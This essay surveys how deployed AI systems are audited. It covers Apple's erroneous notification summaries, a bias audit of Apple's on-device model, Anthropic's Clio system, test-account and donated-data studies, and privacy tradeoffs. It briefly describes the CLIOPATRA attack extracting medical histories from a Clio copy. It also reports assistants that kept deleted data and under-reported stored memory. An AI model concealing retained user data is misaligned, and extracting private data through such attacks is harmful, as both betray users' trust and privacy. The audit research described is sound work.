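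so the company subtracts 0.25 and doubles the result. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a checker with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and it needs a lot of data. With a million reports, a flagged share of 1% would have a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Measuring a share of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about 7.5 billion reports. Apple says it may use privacy-preserving techniques to study overall trends in what its AI processes, for users who have agreed to share analytics.

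### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can use a model on the phone to condense several notifications into one short alert on the lock screen. In November 2024, a summary of three New York Times notifications included the words "Netanyahu arrested", although the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. A journalist posted a screenshot, which the BBC said it could not independently verify.

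The BBC had its own case in December, the week the feature launched in the UK. A summary of three BBC notifications began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reproduces the original notification, which described the "CEO shooting suspect" in an angry outburst outside court. The summary's other two items were accurate. A program that only checked whether the names in the summary appeared in the original notifications would have passed it, because they included Mangione's name.

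The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time. Users could already report a bad summary from their phones, but Apple did not disclose how many had done so. In early January 2025, summaries of BBC notifications included claims that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before it began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple then gave its first formal response, saying that the feature was optional and still in beta. It promised to make clearer which text was a summary and encouraged users to report any unexpected summaries. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label only transfers responsibility to users, who would have to check whether the news was true.

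Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). The BBC said it was pleased that Apple had listened. Apple kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, but no amount of sampling could show that a language model meets that standard.

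Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and said it had improved them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). They now appear in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users can still report a concern. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, people who turn the summaries on for the first time also see a red warning that the summaries may contain errors.

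Apple explained little about what had changed, and reviewers' impressions differ. The 9to5Mac writer used to find about one inaccurate summary a week and could not recall any since the summaries returned. TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* still reported errors and, more often, missing details in summaries of long or multiple messages. Neither writer counted errors in a sample, and a reader can't notice a missing detail without opening the original.

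The BBC was unusually well placed to complain. Each summary appeared on a private screen, but the headlines behind it were public, so anyone with a screenshot could compare the two. The false headline carried the BBC's name, and the BBC could publish a story about it. The suspension didn't cover summaries of messages between friends. If a friend writes "The biopsy scared me, but it was clear" and the phone summarises this as "Biopsy scare", the recipient may worry until they open the message, but the friend never sees the summary and no organisation's reputation suffers.

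### An outside audit of Apple's model

Outsiders can't read the summaries on other people's phones, but they can run the model on their own phones. Apple (2025) introduced a framework that gives app developers direct access to the on-device model. AI Forensics, a non-profit, used it to build a test app and published the results in February 2026.

According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories and made four versions of each, giving the protagonist a different ethnicity in each version. They had the model summarise every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries.

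| Protagonist | Summaries that mentioned ethnicity |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

To study gender, the researchers used 200 real BBC headlines. The summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69% of the time, and more often referred to men by surname alone. The researchers also wrote 70,000 texts about two people with different jobs, followed by a "he" or "she" that could mean either of them (AI Forensics, *On-Device Foundational Biases*, 2026). In 77% of the summaries, the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon. Random guesses would have followed the stereotypes about half the time.

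For another 900 ambiguous texts about traits such as disability and religion, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, without specifying which had tested positive, and the model's summary attributed the result to the gay client. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third the size, invented connections 6% of the time, so a small model can make this mistake less often than Apple's did.

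Press accounts describe the size of the audit differently. The Decoder and AppleInsider both report a total of more than 10,000 summaries, far fewer than 70,000 texts would produce. The ethnicity result doesn't depend on this discrepancy. The gap of 11 percentage points between White and Black protagonists is also larger than chance would explain. It would be more than twice its standard error even if all ten summaries of each version had always agreed, leaving only 200 independent results per group.

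As with the unequal salary advice, no single user could have found this pattern, and even one matched pair would often show no difference. At the rates in the table, summaries of the White and Asian versions would both mention ethnicity or both omit it about 52% of the time. The audit found the pattern because the researchers kept the rest of the text fixed and repeated the test often enough for random differences to average out.

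The same design prevents the audit from showing how often users receive biased summaries. AppleInsider reports that AI Forensics acknowledges its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" rather than natural notifications. Most messages don't contain an ambiguous pronoun and two people with different jobs. If one in 1,000 did, and the model wrongly settled the pronoun in 77% of those, as it did in the test, the error would appear in about 0.08% of all summaries. Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a response from Apple.

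### Clio: grouping conversations that staff don't read

A provider that keeps logs can study them without having its staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with a system that it now calls Anthropic Insights. Clio works in six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
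2. Software groups similar answers with embeddings and k-means, as in the method for grouping user reports.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse.

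Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. They tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, and it placed 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. People also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some requests from long conversations on several topics.

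To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model look for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly judged 98% of a separate set of test examples. They acknowledge that private details could still get through if several stages fail in the same way.

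Clio can also help find a checker's mistakes. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. Groups with many flags but low ratings pointed to false alarms, such as flags on CV advice and on the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Groups with few flags but high ratings pointed to misses, including translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison would not reveal a failure that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked.

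Research staff using Clio see only groups of conversations, but Anthropic also uses it to enforce its rules. For enforcement, Anthropic keeps the small groups and can trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised employees may read flagged conversations. Anthropic used this to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

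#### What grouping hides

Leaving out groups below a minimum size protects the users in them but also hides rare failures. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a wrong drug dose given to 40 people could be left out of the results. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't identify a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent.

The wording of the question can exaggerate problems as well as hide them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault, however minor, in every one. Group descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". The published accuracy figures cover topics, not judgements about how the model behaved. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to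 measure how common a harm is. It recommends asking a question with fixed answers, including one for "nothing notable", and counting the answers.

Such a count is still only a flagged share, and correcting it takes human labels on conversations that the researchers aren't allowed to read. Outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio and received only grouped results. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

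### Test accounts and donated conversations

Most outside researchers have no such arrangement with a provider. They can open their own accounts, and it matters that they test the product people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through their APIs, the connections that developers use. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and API results were more consistent between runs. Changing the API's instructions and settings didn't reliably remove the difference. Providers don't disclose exactly which model version answers on a website, so some of the gap may come from mismatched versions. AI Forensics also used developer access, so its percentages may not exactly match those for Apple's own notification feature.

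Wang and colleagues switched off memory to keep their test accounts alike, which also removed much of the personalisation that real users get. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) left memory on in *FORGETMENOT*. They invented two people, told five AI assistants about these people's health, families and other personal matters, and later asked the assistants about those details. The details were unusual enough that an assistant could hardly have guessed them, so a correct answer had to come from the account's memory.

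In about 3,800 sessions with five assistants, Jarin and colleagues found that the memory pages users can view showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still disclosed some details. A real user would have trouble discovering either fault, since few people keep a list of everything they have told a chatbot. But the study used two invented people, so it can't show how often these faults affect others, and a model graded the results.

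Auditors can also ask real users to run a test for them. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants copied set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and uploaded what the chatbot had stored about them. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper showed that a personalised account and a model with no history can give different answers to the same question. This method combines a controlled question with a real user's history, but it covers only the questions the auditor thought to ask.

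To find failures nobody thought to test for, researchers need conversations that users had for their own reasons. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their data, and for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them. Each history can cover a long period of one person's use. By comparison, a version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations from about 2.6 million users, or fewer than two each on average. Some donors also shared their record of which answers they had rated. Reviewers could label a sample of the answers these donors received and measure what share of failures users report.

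Donated files also show how a chatbot builds a profile of a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory. Researchers can compare each entry with the message before it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, searched those messages for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu to see whether the user had asked ChatGPT to save something. Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of the entries, and 28% of the entries contained personal information.

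| Method | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Unequal treatment, hidden memory and failed deletion | Invented users don't show how often real ones are affected |
| Set questions in real accounts | Effects of a real history on the same question | Covers only the questions auditors choose |
| Donated conversations | Unexpected failures and harm that builds up over time | Donors may differ from other users |

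People choose whether to donate their conversations to researchers, and those whose conversations are embarrassing or distressing have more reason to keep them private. A small group of donors can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a random group of 300 users would have a 74% chance of including nobody it had harmed.

### The case against keeping more conversations

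Auditors could do more if every provider kept every conversation and let them read a sample, but this would increase the risks of leaks and incomplete deletion. Many conversations also include details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to have them shared. Stored conversations can be used for purposes the user didn't expect, and someone who expects a stranger to read the conversation may not ask about an abusive partner.

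Grouping reduces these risks but doesn't eliminate them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack on its real service possible but extremely difficult. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the results from its pilot, and they could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't adequately rule out their attack. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but also hide failures that affect more people than those hidden now.

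A company can estimate how often a common failure occurs without keeping every conversation. A service with 100 million answers a day could keep a random one in 10,000 for review and delete the rest, though that wouldn't be enough to measure very rare failures or gradual harm.

Asking for consent is fairer to users but can bias the result. Suppose 20% of users agree to share their conversations and 0.5% of the answers they receive are failures, while the rate for everyone else is 1.5% because they discuss harder subjects. If users in both groups receive the same number of answers on average, the true rate is 1.3%, but the company would estimate 0.5% no matter how many shared conversations it read.

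Users, rather than the company, can keep the evidence for their reports. Apple already lets people export a record of the requests their devices send to Private Cloud Compute. A phone could also keep its recent notification summaries and the original notifications for a few days. Only the owner could see them and decide whether to attach one to a report.
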